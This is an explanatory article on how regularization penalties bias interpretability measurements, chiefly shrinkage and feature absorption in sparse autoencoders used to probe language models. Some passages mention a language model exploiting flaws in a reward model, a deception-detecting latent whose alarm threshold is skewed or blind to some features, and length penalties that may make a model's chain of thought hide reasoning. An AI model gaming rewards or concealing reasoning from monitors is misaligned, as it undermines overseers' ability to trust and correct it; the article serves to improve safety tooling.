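# How regularization penalties bias what AI alignment tools measure

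## What does it mean for a penalty to bias a measurement?

Regularization is the practice of adding a penalty to a fitting problem. Someone who fits a model to data normally looks for the parameters that leave the smallest error. With regularization they minimise a sum:

error of the fit + λ × penalty

The penalty is a number that grows with some property of the solution, such as the size of its coefficients or how many of them are nonzero. The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how heavily the penalty is weighted. When λ = 0, the solution is the ordinary fit. As λ grows, the solution fits the data less closely and moves towards whatever minimizes the penalty, which is usually zero.

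AI safety researchers use such penalties when they estimate what a neural network represents internally or how long a task it can complete, and developers use them when training the network itself. Researchers then treat the resulting numbers as evidence about the system. In statistics, bias is the difference between the average value of an estimate and the true value. Adding a penalty deliberately introduces bias, often in a predictable direction.

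### Why people add penalties

Some problems have no usable answer without a penalty. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) gives the example of logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If the data separate the two classes perfectly, some of the best-fitting coefficients are infinite, and even a small penalty on their size makes them finite. A similar difficulty arises when there are more unknowns than data points, because infinitely many solutions fit the data exactly.

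*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996), which introduced the lasso, the best-known penalised regression, gives two further reasons for using a penalty. The first is that ordinary least-squares estimates tend to have low bias but large variance, meaning that they vary widely from one sample to the next, so shrinking them can improve predictions. The second is readability, since an analyst with many predictors would like to know which few matter most.

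Three penalties recur throughout this subject. L0 is the number of nonzero entries in the solution, L1 is the sum of their absolute values, and L2, when used as a penalty, is the sum of their squares. Statisticians call regression with an L1 penalty the lasso and regression with an L2 penalty ridge regression. An analyst who wants a short list of causes would ideally penalize L0. But *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) points out that finding the best subset of predictors is NP-hard, so the search can become infeasible as the number of candidates grows. Ryan Tibshirani's *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression* explains why L1 is the tractable substitute. In the family of norms that raise each entry to a power p, exact zeros require p of at most 1, and convexity (a bowl-shaped problem with no false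 minima) requires p of at least 1, so only p = 1 allows both.

### A worked example

The smallest possible fitting problem has one observed value, z, and one estimate to choose, w. The error is ½(z − w)², so without a penalty the answer is w = z. We can then add a penalty with λ = 1 and try it on two observed values, 5 and 0.8.

With the L2 penalty ½w², the slope of the total is (w − z) + w, which is zero at w = z/2. The penalty therefore halves both values, from 5 to 2.5 and from 0.8 to 0.4.

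With the L1 penalty, |w|, the slope of the total for positive w is (w − z) + 1, which reaches zero at w = z − 1, so z = 5 gives w = 4. For z = 0.8 the formula would give −0.2, but it doesn't apply to negative w, where the slope of the penalty changes sign. The total rises in both directions from zero, so the minimum is at w = 0. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. It moves each value toward zero by a constant and sets values smaller in magnitude than that constant to zero.

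An L0 penalty adds 1 to the loss for any nonzero estimate, whatever its size. Setting the 5 to zero would add 12.5 in error, which is more than the penalty, so the estimate stays at 5, but setting the 0.8 to zero adds only 0.32, so that estimate becomes zero.

| Observed value | No penalty | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

L2 shrinks all values by the same factor, so the larger value is still 6.25 times the smaller. L1 subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each value, which changes the ratios even among values that remain nonzero. When that amount is 1, observed values of 5 and 2 become 4 and 1, and their ratio rises from 2.5 to 4. L1 therefore makes weak signals look weaker relative to strong ones than they are, since a reading of 2 loses half its size while a reading of 10 loses only a tenth.

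This behaviour holds when the parts of the solution do not overlap. When they do, L2 no longer shrinks everything by the same factor. Hastie shows that it shrinks most along the directions in which the data vary least. The fit keeps 90% of the true coefficient along a direction where the squared spread of the data is nine times λ, but only 10% where it is a ninth of λ. Under L1, an individual lasso coefficient can be larger than the unpenalised coefficient on the same selected parts, as Ryan Tibshirani notes, although the sum of absolute values is always smaller. Shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of a quantity because a penalty pulls it towards zero, is therefore a safe prediction for the total but only a likely one for any single part.

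### Shrinkage, selection and ties

Reducing the 5 to a 4 is shrinkage, but reducing the 0.8 to 0 removes a part of the answer. A reader of the penalised fit sees one cause where there were two, and nothing in the output shows that the other is missing.

Selection can also err by including too much. One of Robert Tibshirani's simulations had twenty observations and eight candidate predictors, three of which had real effects. The lasso selected exactly those three in 2.5% of runs. It selected a set containing all three in 95.5% of runs, usually with a few irrelevant ones. Best-subset selection, the L0 method, found the exact set in 24% of runs but missed at least one of the three in nearly half. Some theorems show that the lasso recovers the right set, but they assume that the irrelevant predictors are nearly unrelated to the relevant ones and that every real effect exceeds a minimum size.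 Ryan Tibshirani considers such assumptions hard to believe in any real problem.

Penalties also determine which solution is chosen when several fit the data equally well, an effect that is easy to overlook. Suppose two inputs are exact copies of each other and fitting the data requires their coefficients to sum to 6. Coefficients of 6 and 0 fit exactly as well as 3 and 3. The sum of squares is 36 for the first pair and 18 for the second, so L2 splits the coefficient equally. L0 puts all of it on one copy. The L1 penalty is 6 for both pairs, so it favors neither. If an analyst used L2 and reported that both inputs matter equally, that result would come from the penalty, because the data contain no evidence about how to divide the coefficient.

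As λ falls towards zero, the 2.5 in the worked example rises back to 5, but the penalty still breaks the tie the same way. With more unknowns than observations, infinitely many solutions can fit the data exactly. Hastie's formulas show that the ridge solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients as λ shrinks to zero.

Sometimes a penalty's whole purpose is to choose among equally accurate solutions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, explains that a network's internal state can be broken into components in many equally accurate ways, because a dense set of components can be rotated into another that reconstructs the state just as well. A sparsity penalty favors decompositions that use few components at a time. This is a sensible way to look for the network's features if it really does combine only a few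 at a time, but the penalty will produce a sparse description even if it doesn't.

### When a biased estimate is the better one

A penalty can be worth using despite the bias it adds, because the expected squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance, and the penalty reduces the variance.

Consider an observed value that equals the truth plus random noise with variance 1. Using the observation itself as the estimate is unbiased and gives an expected squared error of 1. Halving the observation cuts the variance to a quarter but introduces a bias of half the true value. If the truth is 0.8, the halved estimate has an expected squared error of 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, less than half that of the unbiased estimate. If the truth is 5, the error rises to 6.25 + 0.25 = 6.5. The two estimates have equal expected error when the true value is about 1.7.

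Larger simulations follow the same pattern. When Robert Tibshirani simulated eight predictors that all had the same modest effect, ridge regression had a median error of 2.30, compared with 6.50 for least squares, and the lasso fell in between. When one predictor had a large effect and the other seven had none, the lasso reduced the error from 2.89 to about 1, while ridge regression raised it to 3.53. In a wider set of comparisons, Hastie and colleagues found that the lasso generally predicts better than best-subset selection when the signal is weak relative to the noise, and worse when the signal is strong. Real data are often noisy enough for shrinkage to improve predictions.

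Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the model on part of the data at several values of λ, test each fit on the rest, and keep the value that predicts best. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, in its account of ridge regression, that at the best value, loosening the penalty slightly would add as much variance as it removed in squared bias. Some bias generally remains at that value. Good performance on held-out data is therefore a reason to trust a penalised model's predictions, but a much weaker reason to trust the size of any coefficient in it.

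Averaging reduces variance but doesn't remove bias. The mean of a thousand independent readings has a thousandth of the variance of one reading, but if every reading is a fifth too low, the mean is also a fifth too low. A comparison between two groups of readings can also be biased if the penalty affects one group more than the other.

### Selecting first and refitting afterwards

The classical remedy is to use the lasso only to select which coefficients are nonzero, then fit those again by ordinary least squares, with no penalty. In the worked example, this refit restores the 5 that the penalty had shrunk to 4.

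*Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* (Belloni and Chernozhukov, 2010) shows when it is safe to refit by least squares on the components the lasso selects. The refitted estimator has a smaller bias than the lasso, and its error falls at least as fast as the lasso's as the sample grows. This holds even when the lasso misses some of the true components, because those tend to have small coefficients and leaving them out adds little error. When the lasso selects exactly the right set, the refit performs as well as if the set had been known beforehand, but Belloni and Chernozhukov regard perfect selection as a rather special case.

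The relaxed lasso partly corrects the shrinkage by taking a weighted average of the penalised and refitted coefficients. For example, an even mixture of a penalised 4 and a refitted 5 gives 4.5. Cross-validation can choose the weight. Hastie and colleagues called the relaxed lasso the overall winner of their comparisons because it did about as well as the lasso on weak signals and as well as best-subset selection on strong ones. Refitting can also be applied to the tools of AI research. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found that, in a toy network, refitting raised the strengths reported under an L1 penalty by 22.5%.

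A refit corrects only the magnitudes of the coefficients the penalty kept, so the 0.8 stays at zero. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) notes generally that the relaxed lasso inherits the lasso's selection errors. A refit also preserves the penalty's choice in any tie. Even the refitted values can be wrong. If a dropped predictor was positively correlated with one that was kept, the kept predictor's coefficient can absorb part of the dropped one's effect and come out too large.

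Shrinking one quantity can create a spurious effect in another. Economists encountered this problem when they used penalised fits as a step in estimating the effect of a treatment. They first fit the outcome to many background variables. The penalty makes that fit understate the effects of those variables, and part of what it leaves unexplained is wrongly attributed to the treatment. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) calls this regularization bias. Its remedy is to predict the treatment from the background variables as well, and to use only the part of the treatment that this second fit leaves unexplained, so that small errors in the two fits largely cancel. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes this problem from overfitting bias, which it addresses by using different portions of the data to fit the models and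 estimate the effect.

### Penalties in the instrument and penalties in training

Some penalties are part of the tools used to examine AI systems, and others are part of the training of the models those tools measure.

Most of the instruments start from a language model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token (a word or piece of a word) when the model processes text. Researchers look for directions in the space of activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or an intention.

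A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the common form that Zhao describes, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the L1 norm of the weights on the dictionary entries. Each entry, with its direction and its weight on a given input, is called a latent.

A linear probe is simpler. Researchers collect activations from examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. Because activations can have thousands of dimensions and labelled examples may be few, researchers often add an L2 penalty to keep the fit stable. Capability curves can also be fitted with a penalty. The evaluation organisation METR fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the length of a task, and for a time it penalised the curve's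 slope.

The model under study stays fixed in all of these, so if a researcher reruns the instrument on the same activations with a different λ and gets a different answer, the difference comes from the instrument. This makes the bias fairly easy to test for in principle.

Training penalties change the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to those preferences, then train the language model to score well on the reward model. Without restraint, the language model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, so developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model moves too far from the reference model, the version it started from.

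The distance in that penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is 0 if the distribution hasn't changed, and about 0.37 nats if a coin shifts from even odds to 90% heads.

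Many current models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of bad intentions or cheating. Long reasoning is expensive, so developers may also penalize length by subtracting from the reward for each additional token.

When a penalty changes the thing being measured, a changed reading may be accurate. Zhao gives an example from small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Such a network can first memorise its training examples and only much later begin to get unseen sums right. An L2 penalty on the network's weights can help to bring this about by again breaking a tie, this time inside the model: it moves the network from a memorised table towards a general rule that fits the training examples equally well. A test on unseen sums would correctly show higher accuracy after the change,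 so it would be wrong to call the result an artefact of the penalty.

A training penalty biases a measurement only relative to a further claim that the measurement is used to support. For example, the preferences a model shows after RLHF with a KL penalty are really its preferences, but they may be a poor estimate of what the human raters preferred. Similarly, a token count correctly measures that a chain of thought has become shorter, but it can't show whether the model now reasons less or reasons as much and writes less of it down.

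## How far do L1 penalties understate the strength of features?

The first sparse autoencoders trained on language models used an L1 penalty, which shrinks feature activations toward zero, as it shrinks coefficients in the lasso. The amount of shrinkage depends on details of the loss that differ between research groups.

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent activations f, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂:

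f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise the average loss over many activations. The columns of W_dec are the latents' directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so every fᵢ is zero or positive, and the L1 norm is their sum. A latent "fires" when its activation fᵢ is above zero.

As written, this loss can be lowered by rescaling alone. Dividing every latent activation by ten and making every decoder direction ten times as long would cut the penalty by 90% without changing the reconstruction or which latents fire. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) follows the usual practice of fixing every direction at length 1. The AI company Anthropic, in the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, instead leaves the lengths free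 and penalises each activation multiplied by the length of its direction, a product that rescaling cannot change. Under both rules, L1 penalises and shrinks the length of each latent's contribution to the reconstruction.

### What the formula predicts

Wright and Sharkey worked out the size of the effect in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024). Their loss divides the squared error by d, the number of entries in the activation. Suppose that only one feature is present, with true strength g, and that the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it. If the SAE reports a strength of a, the loss is

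(g − a)²/d + λa

Its slope with respect to a is −2(g − a)/d + λ, which is zero at

a = g − λd/2

This is soft thresholding again. The SAE reports each feature as weaker by λd/2, and features weaker than λd/2 vanish.

Wright and Sharkey trained their SAEs with λ = 0.002 on activations with 512 entries, so the formula predicts that the penalty lowers each feature's measured strength by 0.512. A feature of strength 5 would be measured as 4.488, about a tenth too low. A feature of strength 1 would be measured as 0.488, less than half its true strength, and one of strength 0.5 would be measured as zero.

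The division by d is easy to miss and makes a large difference. Without it, the penalty subtracts λ/2. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' example, λ = 1, so a feature of strength 1 is measured as 1/2. Anthropic, which also doesn't divide by d, suggested λ = 5 as a default. That is 2,500 times larger than 0.002 but subtracts only about five times as much (2.5), and from activations that Anthropic had first rescaled to a standard average length. A value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the rest of the loss and the scale of the data.

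### The Pythia-70m experiment

To test whether real dictionaries shrink in this way, Wright and Sharkey trained one SAE for each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model with 70 million parameters. Each SAE had 2,048 latents, four times the number of entries in the activation. The average number of latents that fired per token ranged from 13 to 81 across the SAEs.

The first measurement was the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the original activation. The second was the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, when its activations were replaced with the reconstructions.

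They then refitted the SAEs without the penalty, training the decoder and a scale factor for each latent on 100 million tokens. They kept the encoder frozen so that the same latents fired as before.

| Layer | Length ratio, original | Length ratio, refitted | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.977 | 93.8 | 78.8 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.948 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
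| 3 | 0.845 | 0.931 | 85.3 | 75.2 |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.923 | 85.1 | 75.7 |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.929 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 1.001 | 73.2 | 61.3 |

In five of the six layers, the original reconstructions were 11% to 16% too short, and the refit removed between 45% and 80% of that shortfall. Reconstructions in the last layer hardly shrank. This would be consistent with the formula if activations there were much larger, because subtracting a fixed amount would then remove a smaller share of each.

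Averaged over the layers, the refit closed 24% of the gap in perplexity between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. Training only the scale factors and an offset, with the directions frozen too, closed about 16%. So most of the damage remained after the magnitudes were corrected. The encoder had to stay frozen because many more latents fired in the variants that also trained parts of it, where no penalty was left to keep them at zero.

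The length ratio is a rough measure of shrinkage because it also falls when an SAE misses features. Take an activation with two parts at right angles, of sizes 3 and 4, so its length is 5. An SAE that misses the first part and reports the second perfectly has a length ratio of 4/5, although it hasn't shrunk the part it found. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a different measure, γ, defined so that dividing all the reconstructions by γ gives the smallest squared error. In this example γ is 1. If the SAE reported the 4 as a 3, γ would fall to 0.75. Missing features probably cause some of the 11% to 16% shortfall in Pythia, which would also help explain why the refitted ratios mostly stay below 1.

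Under the formula, every feature loses the same amount, so a refit should multiply weak features by more than strong ones, and how often a feature fires shouldn't matter. The refit did tend to multiply weak features by more, with a correlation of −0.71 between the logarithm of a feature's strength and the factor. But the factor also had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of the feature's frequency. The dependence on frequency remained when Wright and Sharkey held strength constant, and when they looked at the amount added instead of the factor.

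Regression dilution can also cause underestimation, independently of the penalty. In an ordinary regression, noise in an input lowers that input's coefficient. A rare feature's latent may be noisy because a large share of its firings can come from accidental overlap with other features. But that noise arises in the encoder, which the refit did not change, so it can't explain why frequent features needed larger corrections. The experiment did not show why they did.

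The frequency result is a good reason not to correct for the L1 penalty by adding λd/2 back to every activation. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every feature only when features don't overlap, and they must overlap in a dictionary with four times as many directions as dimensions.

### Separating detection from magnitude

Later designs are meant to avoid the shrinkage during training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues base theirs on the observation that an L1 encoder uses one number both to detect which features are present and to estimate how strong they are. Some pressure towards sparsity is necessary for detection, but it only adds bias to the estimates of strength.

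A Gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent. The first acts as a gate, and the latent fires if it is above zero. The second sets the latent's magnitude, and the L1 penalty doesn't apply to it. Gradient descent can't train through an on-off gate, so the penalty applies to the gate's number before the cut-off. A further loss term trains the gate to detect useful features by measuring how well the decoder could reconstruct the activation from the gate numbers alone. The two computations share their directions and differ only in scale and offset, so the design needs little extra compute.

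In tests on a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, a larger relative of Pythia-70m, γ was close to 1 for Gated SAEs. For L1 SAEs, it was below 1 and fell further as λ rose. Gated SAEs also needed about half as many firing latents as L1 SAEs for comparable reconstruction.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that removing shrinkage explains only a small part of that gain. They took an ordinary L1 SAE, froze its directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. The L1 penalty had apparently also led training to worse directions, which correcting the magnitudes can't fix. The Pythia refit is further evidence of this.

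TopK is a simpler fix that keeps the k largest latent activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used it to train dictionaries at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The loss is then only the reconstruction error, so training no longer favors smaller activations. Researchers can also set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. However, every token gets exactly k latents, regardless of its complexity. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) removes this restriction by fixing only the average over a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

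JumpReLU, used in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent its own threshold. It sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The paper combines JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount to the loss for each latent that fires. As in the worked example with 5 and 0.8, this penalty can remove a value but doesn't shrink one that stays.

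The thresholds are hard to train because the count of firing latents for any single input changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. But the average count over many inputs falls smoothly as a threshold rises. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that average slope from the activations that land within a narrow window around the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the loss as long as the latents it switches off were improving the reconstruction by less than λ.

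Anthropic's researchers instead tried changing the shape of the penalty, replacing L1 with a tanh function, which rises like L1 near zero and then levels off (*Circuits Updates*, February 2024). This penalty still pushes weakly active latents toward zero, but it is almost the same for an activation of 5 as for one of 6. Reconstruction improved at a given sparsity, often by a wide margin. But many more latents fired very frequently, some on over 10% of inputs, and the researchers found the latents much harder to interpret. They dropped the idea without finding out why this happened.

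Anthropic came to doubt that decision within months. For the June issue of *Circuits Updates* (2024), its staff compared L1, Gated and TopK dictionaries and found frequently firing latents in the Gated and TopK ones as well. They scored 100 latents without knowing which dictionary each came from and saw no difference in quality. They concluded that the tanh result might have been less of a problem than they had thought, at least for large and very sparse dictionaries. By January 2025, the recipe in *Circuits Updates* (2025) combined JumpReLU with a tanh penalty. With the constants given there, the penalty's slope at an activation of 1 is about a thousandth of its slope at zero, so it should hardly shrink strong latents.

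### Testing a dictionary for shrinkage

Gao and colleagues also devised a test that works on any dictionary. They run the encoder, record which latents fire, and freeze that selection and the decoder. Then they search for the non-negative magnitudes that minimise the reconstruction error. If a penalty had shrunk the encoder's magnitudes, the search should raise most of them, whereas unbiased magnitudes should move up or down with no overall trend.

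On language model activations, the search raised the magnitudes of L1 dictionaries on average but showed no trend for TopK dictionaries. It improved reconstruction for both. Even after refinement, the L1 dictionaries reconstructed less accurately than the TopK ones, which is further evidence that shrinkage is not the only harm L1 causes.

Bal repeated the test in July 2026 on a toy network that represents 32 known features in 8 dimensions. Bal compared one L1 dictionary with one TopK dictionary, each with about four latents firing per input.

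| | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in magnitude after refitting | +22.5% | −0.05% |
| Reduction in reconstruction error | 91.2% | 64.8% |

A 22.5% increase means that the L1 readings were roughly 18% below their refitted values. The direction of the change matters more than the improvement in fit, as the second row shows. Refitting also greatly improved the TopK dictionary's fit, because its encoder estimates magnitudes imperfectly, but those errors were as likely to be too high as too low.

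The 91% is a reduction in the L1 dictionary's own error, so it doesn't contradict the finding that refinement closed only part of the gap to TopK. In this toy case, the refit may have closed the whole gap. Across three training runs, Bal measured an average error of 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK at these settings, and a 91% cut would take the L1 error well below TopK's. But the L1 dictionaries contained good matches for only 77% of the features that the network represented well, while the TopK dictionaries contained good matches for all of them. A refitted dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations accurately and still use the wrong directions.

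These measurements don't yield a single correction factor. The toy readings were about 18% too low, and the Pythia reconstructions were 11% to 16% too small, for partly different reasons. Both figures depend on λ and on the strength of the features. An average also understates the loss for weak features, which lose the most.

### Which safety uses need correct magnitudes?

Suppose a safety team finds a latent that seems to represent deception and sets an alarm for when its activation passes 1. If the dictionary subtracts 0.512, as the formula predicts for Pythia, the alarm won't go off until the true strength passes 1.512. The gap is harmless if the team chose the threshold by running labelled examples through the same dictionary, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of one latent's readings. It becomes a problem if they reuse the threshold with a dictionary trained with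 a different λ, or use one threshold for many latents.

Comparisons between features are less reliable, because the penalty can lower strong and weak features by the same amount. If it lowered each by 0.512, true strengths of 2 and 1 would be measured as 1.488 and 0.488, and the first feature would look about three times as strong as the second instead of twice. A list of the most active features on a suspicious input would favor those that fire strongly and might omit weaker ones that matter just as much. The penalty can distort comparisons between two models in a similar way.

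Ablation means removing a feature from the model's activation to see how the model's behaviour changes. Researchers usually subtract the latent's direction multiplied by its reported activation. If a feature of strength 2 has a reported activation of 1.488, about a quarter of it remains, and the experiment will tend to understate how much the model relies on it. In an experiment of this kind with an L1 dictionary, Anthropic set latents to zero or doubled them and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The model responded more strongly to these changes than to other disturbances of similar size. Shrinkage is less likely to distort that comparison than an absolute estimate of a feature's importance.

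In steering, researchers add a latent's direction to the activation to strengthen the feature. The shrinkage makes them steer too weakly if they set the strength to some multiple of the latent's usual activation, but it doesn't matter if they choose the strength by trying several values and checking the model's output.

Other uses don't require accurate activation strengths. Researchers often work out what a latent represents by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, which only requires the activations to be in the right order. Searching for all the conversations in which a feature appears only requires the latent to fire when it should, though an L1 dictionary will still miss features that fall below its threshold.

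Unbiased magnitudes don't guarantee detection either. Bal looked at 22 features that a TopK dictionary had matched well. For two of them, the matching latent never fired in 500 samples that contained the feature, although its direction was almost exactly parallel to the feature's. The toy network had stored these features in pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The dictionary had one latent for each pair, and since activations can't be negative, it fired for only one of the two. A monitor built on that latent would have missed the other feature, even though pushing the latent in reverse could still steer it.

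### Do current dictionaries still use L1?

The large public sets of SAEs have mostly stopped using the L1 penalty. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their L0 penalty grows with the square of the distance between the number of firing latents and a target, and a second penalty discourages latents that fire too often. These SAEs still fix every decoder direction at length 1. An L0 penalty doesn't need this, since rescaling latents doesn't change how many fire, but the fixed length keeps the magnitudes of different latents comparable. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a smaller public collection, uses BatchTopK throughout.

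Users of these tools know about the problem too. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which compares a language model's activity with and without written reasoning, uses TopK explicitly to avoid L1's shrinkage bias.

Researchers still use L1 in two ways. They run experiments on older dictionaries trained with it, which remain available. Bal, for example, tested a published set for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. L1 is also still a common baseline in research on training methods. *Aligned Training* (2026) calls it the standard SAE penalty and combines its own method with p-annealing, which replaces the sum of the activations with the sum of their p-th powers and lowers p towards zero during training, so the penalty gradually approaches L0. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps an L1 penalty but applies a smaller penalty coefficient to latents whose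 average activation is high. The coefficient has a minimum, for example a tenth of its ordinary value, so a little shrinkage remains by design.

An L1 term may also be worth adding to a dictionary that doesn't need one for sparsity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines why TopK dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points can end up with different latents. In GPT-2, much of the variation in the activations lies along a single direction. A dictionary can represent that direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. Both reconstruct the direction perfectly, so TopK alone doesn't favor either as long as both stay within the limit of k latents.

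An L1 penalty favors latents that align closely with the dominant direction. Latents that point only partly along it need larger activations to produce the same total, so they are penalized more. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, without the penalty, latents that pointed slightly towards the dominant direction made up 93.6% of the 50 most important ones. At the heaviest penalty, the share was 73%, and dictionaries from different starting points were more similar.

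A safety team might accept some shrinkage in exchange for latents that recur across training runs, since a latent that appears in only one of five runs is weak evidence about the model. The team might also be able to avoid the shrinkage by training with the penalty and then refitting the magnitudes without it.

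## Does removing the L1 penalty remove the bias from sparse dictionaries?

Replacing L1 with TopK or JumpReLU largely stops a dictionary from underestimating how strongly the features it finds activate, but the dictionary can still learn the wrong features. Both methods still push it to use few latents at a time, and sometimes it does that best by learning latents that don't correspond to any single feature of the model.

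### Feature absorption

When a language model processes the word "short", it may represent both which word it is and that the word starts with S. The first fact implies the second. A researcher would like one latent for each fact, with both firing on "short". But the dictionary can represent both facts with the "short" latent alone if that latent's direction also includes the "starts with S" direction. The "starts with S" latent then doesn't fire on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

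Take 100 words that start with S, ten of which are "short", and ignore every other feature:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Latents active on any other S-word | 1 | 1 |
| Total activations over the 100 words | 110 | 100 |
| Words on which the "starts with S" latent fires | 100 | 90 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the preference for sparsity selects the one in which the general latent misses a tenth of its cases.

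Chanin and colleagues prove that an L1 penalty steadily encourages this absorption. Let δ be the share of the "starts with S" direction that the "short" latent has absorbed. On the word "short", the general latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the specific one has an activation of 1. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the activations sum to 2 − δ, so training lowers the loss by raising δ to 1. The proof lets the specific latent's direction grow longer as it absorbs more. If every direction must have length 1, the sum still falls steadily as δ rises, but only from 2 to about 1.41.

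Unlike the L1 penalty, an L0 count stays at 2 along this path until the general latent switches off completely. But TopK training can still lead to absorption, because each latent saved on one feature can represent another. In a toy dataset with 12 features, a BatchTopK dictionary with no L1 term showed clear absorption.

The features don't have to fit the hierarchy perfectly either. In another toy test, the specific feature appeared together with the general one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The general latent's activation was 1 when its feature appeared alone but only 0.67 when both were present.

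Absorption can also run the other way, with a general latent replacing specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this pays under an L0 penalty. Suppose that k related features, such as apple, banana and pear, are active at once, and that each differs from a shared "fruit" direction by a residual of size α. Using k separate latents costs kλ and leaves no error. Using only the shared latent costs λ and leaves an error of kα². The shared latent is therefore cheaper whenever

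λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. In synthetic data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings tested. The "short" case has no such threshold because absorption there adds no error, so any positive penalty is enough to cause it.

### The missing "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using the first letter of a word, because this concept has unambiguous labels. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, for the first letters of words. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations, then searched Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU dictionaries, for the latent that best matched each probe.

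Latent 6510 in layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of a detector's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it catches), and a perfect detector scores 1. But latent 6510 did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", was active instead.

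Latent 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

Chanin and colleagues used an ablation to test whether the model used that contribution. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they deleted only the part of latent 1085 that lay along the probe's direction and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. The model had therefore been using the S information in latent 1085, which is good evidence that the gap in latent 6510 comes from the dictionary and not from the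 model.

The same pattern appeared in every set of dictionaries tested, including L1 dictionaries for two other small models and TopK dictionaries for one of them. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Sparser dictionaries tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, and denser ones the reverse, but no dictionary's latents matched the probes.

### How SAEBench measures absorption

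Chanin and colleagues expected the original measure to undercount. It counts a case only if the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent has a clearly larger ablation effect than the rest. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information to a later position in the prompt, so changing the original word no longer affects the answer.

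Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, replaced the ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. They multiply each latent's activation by the component of its direction along the probe's direction. If M is the total from the main first-letter latents and A the total from other latents that contribute positively, then

absorption score = A / (A + M)

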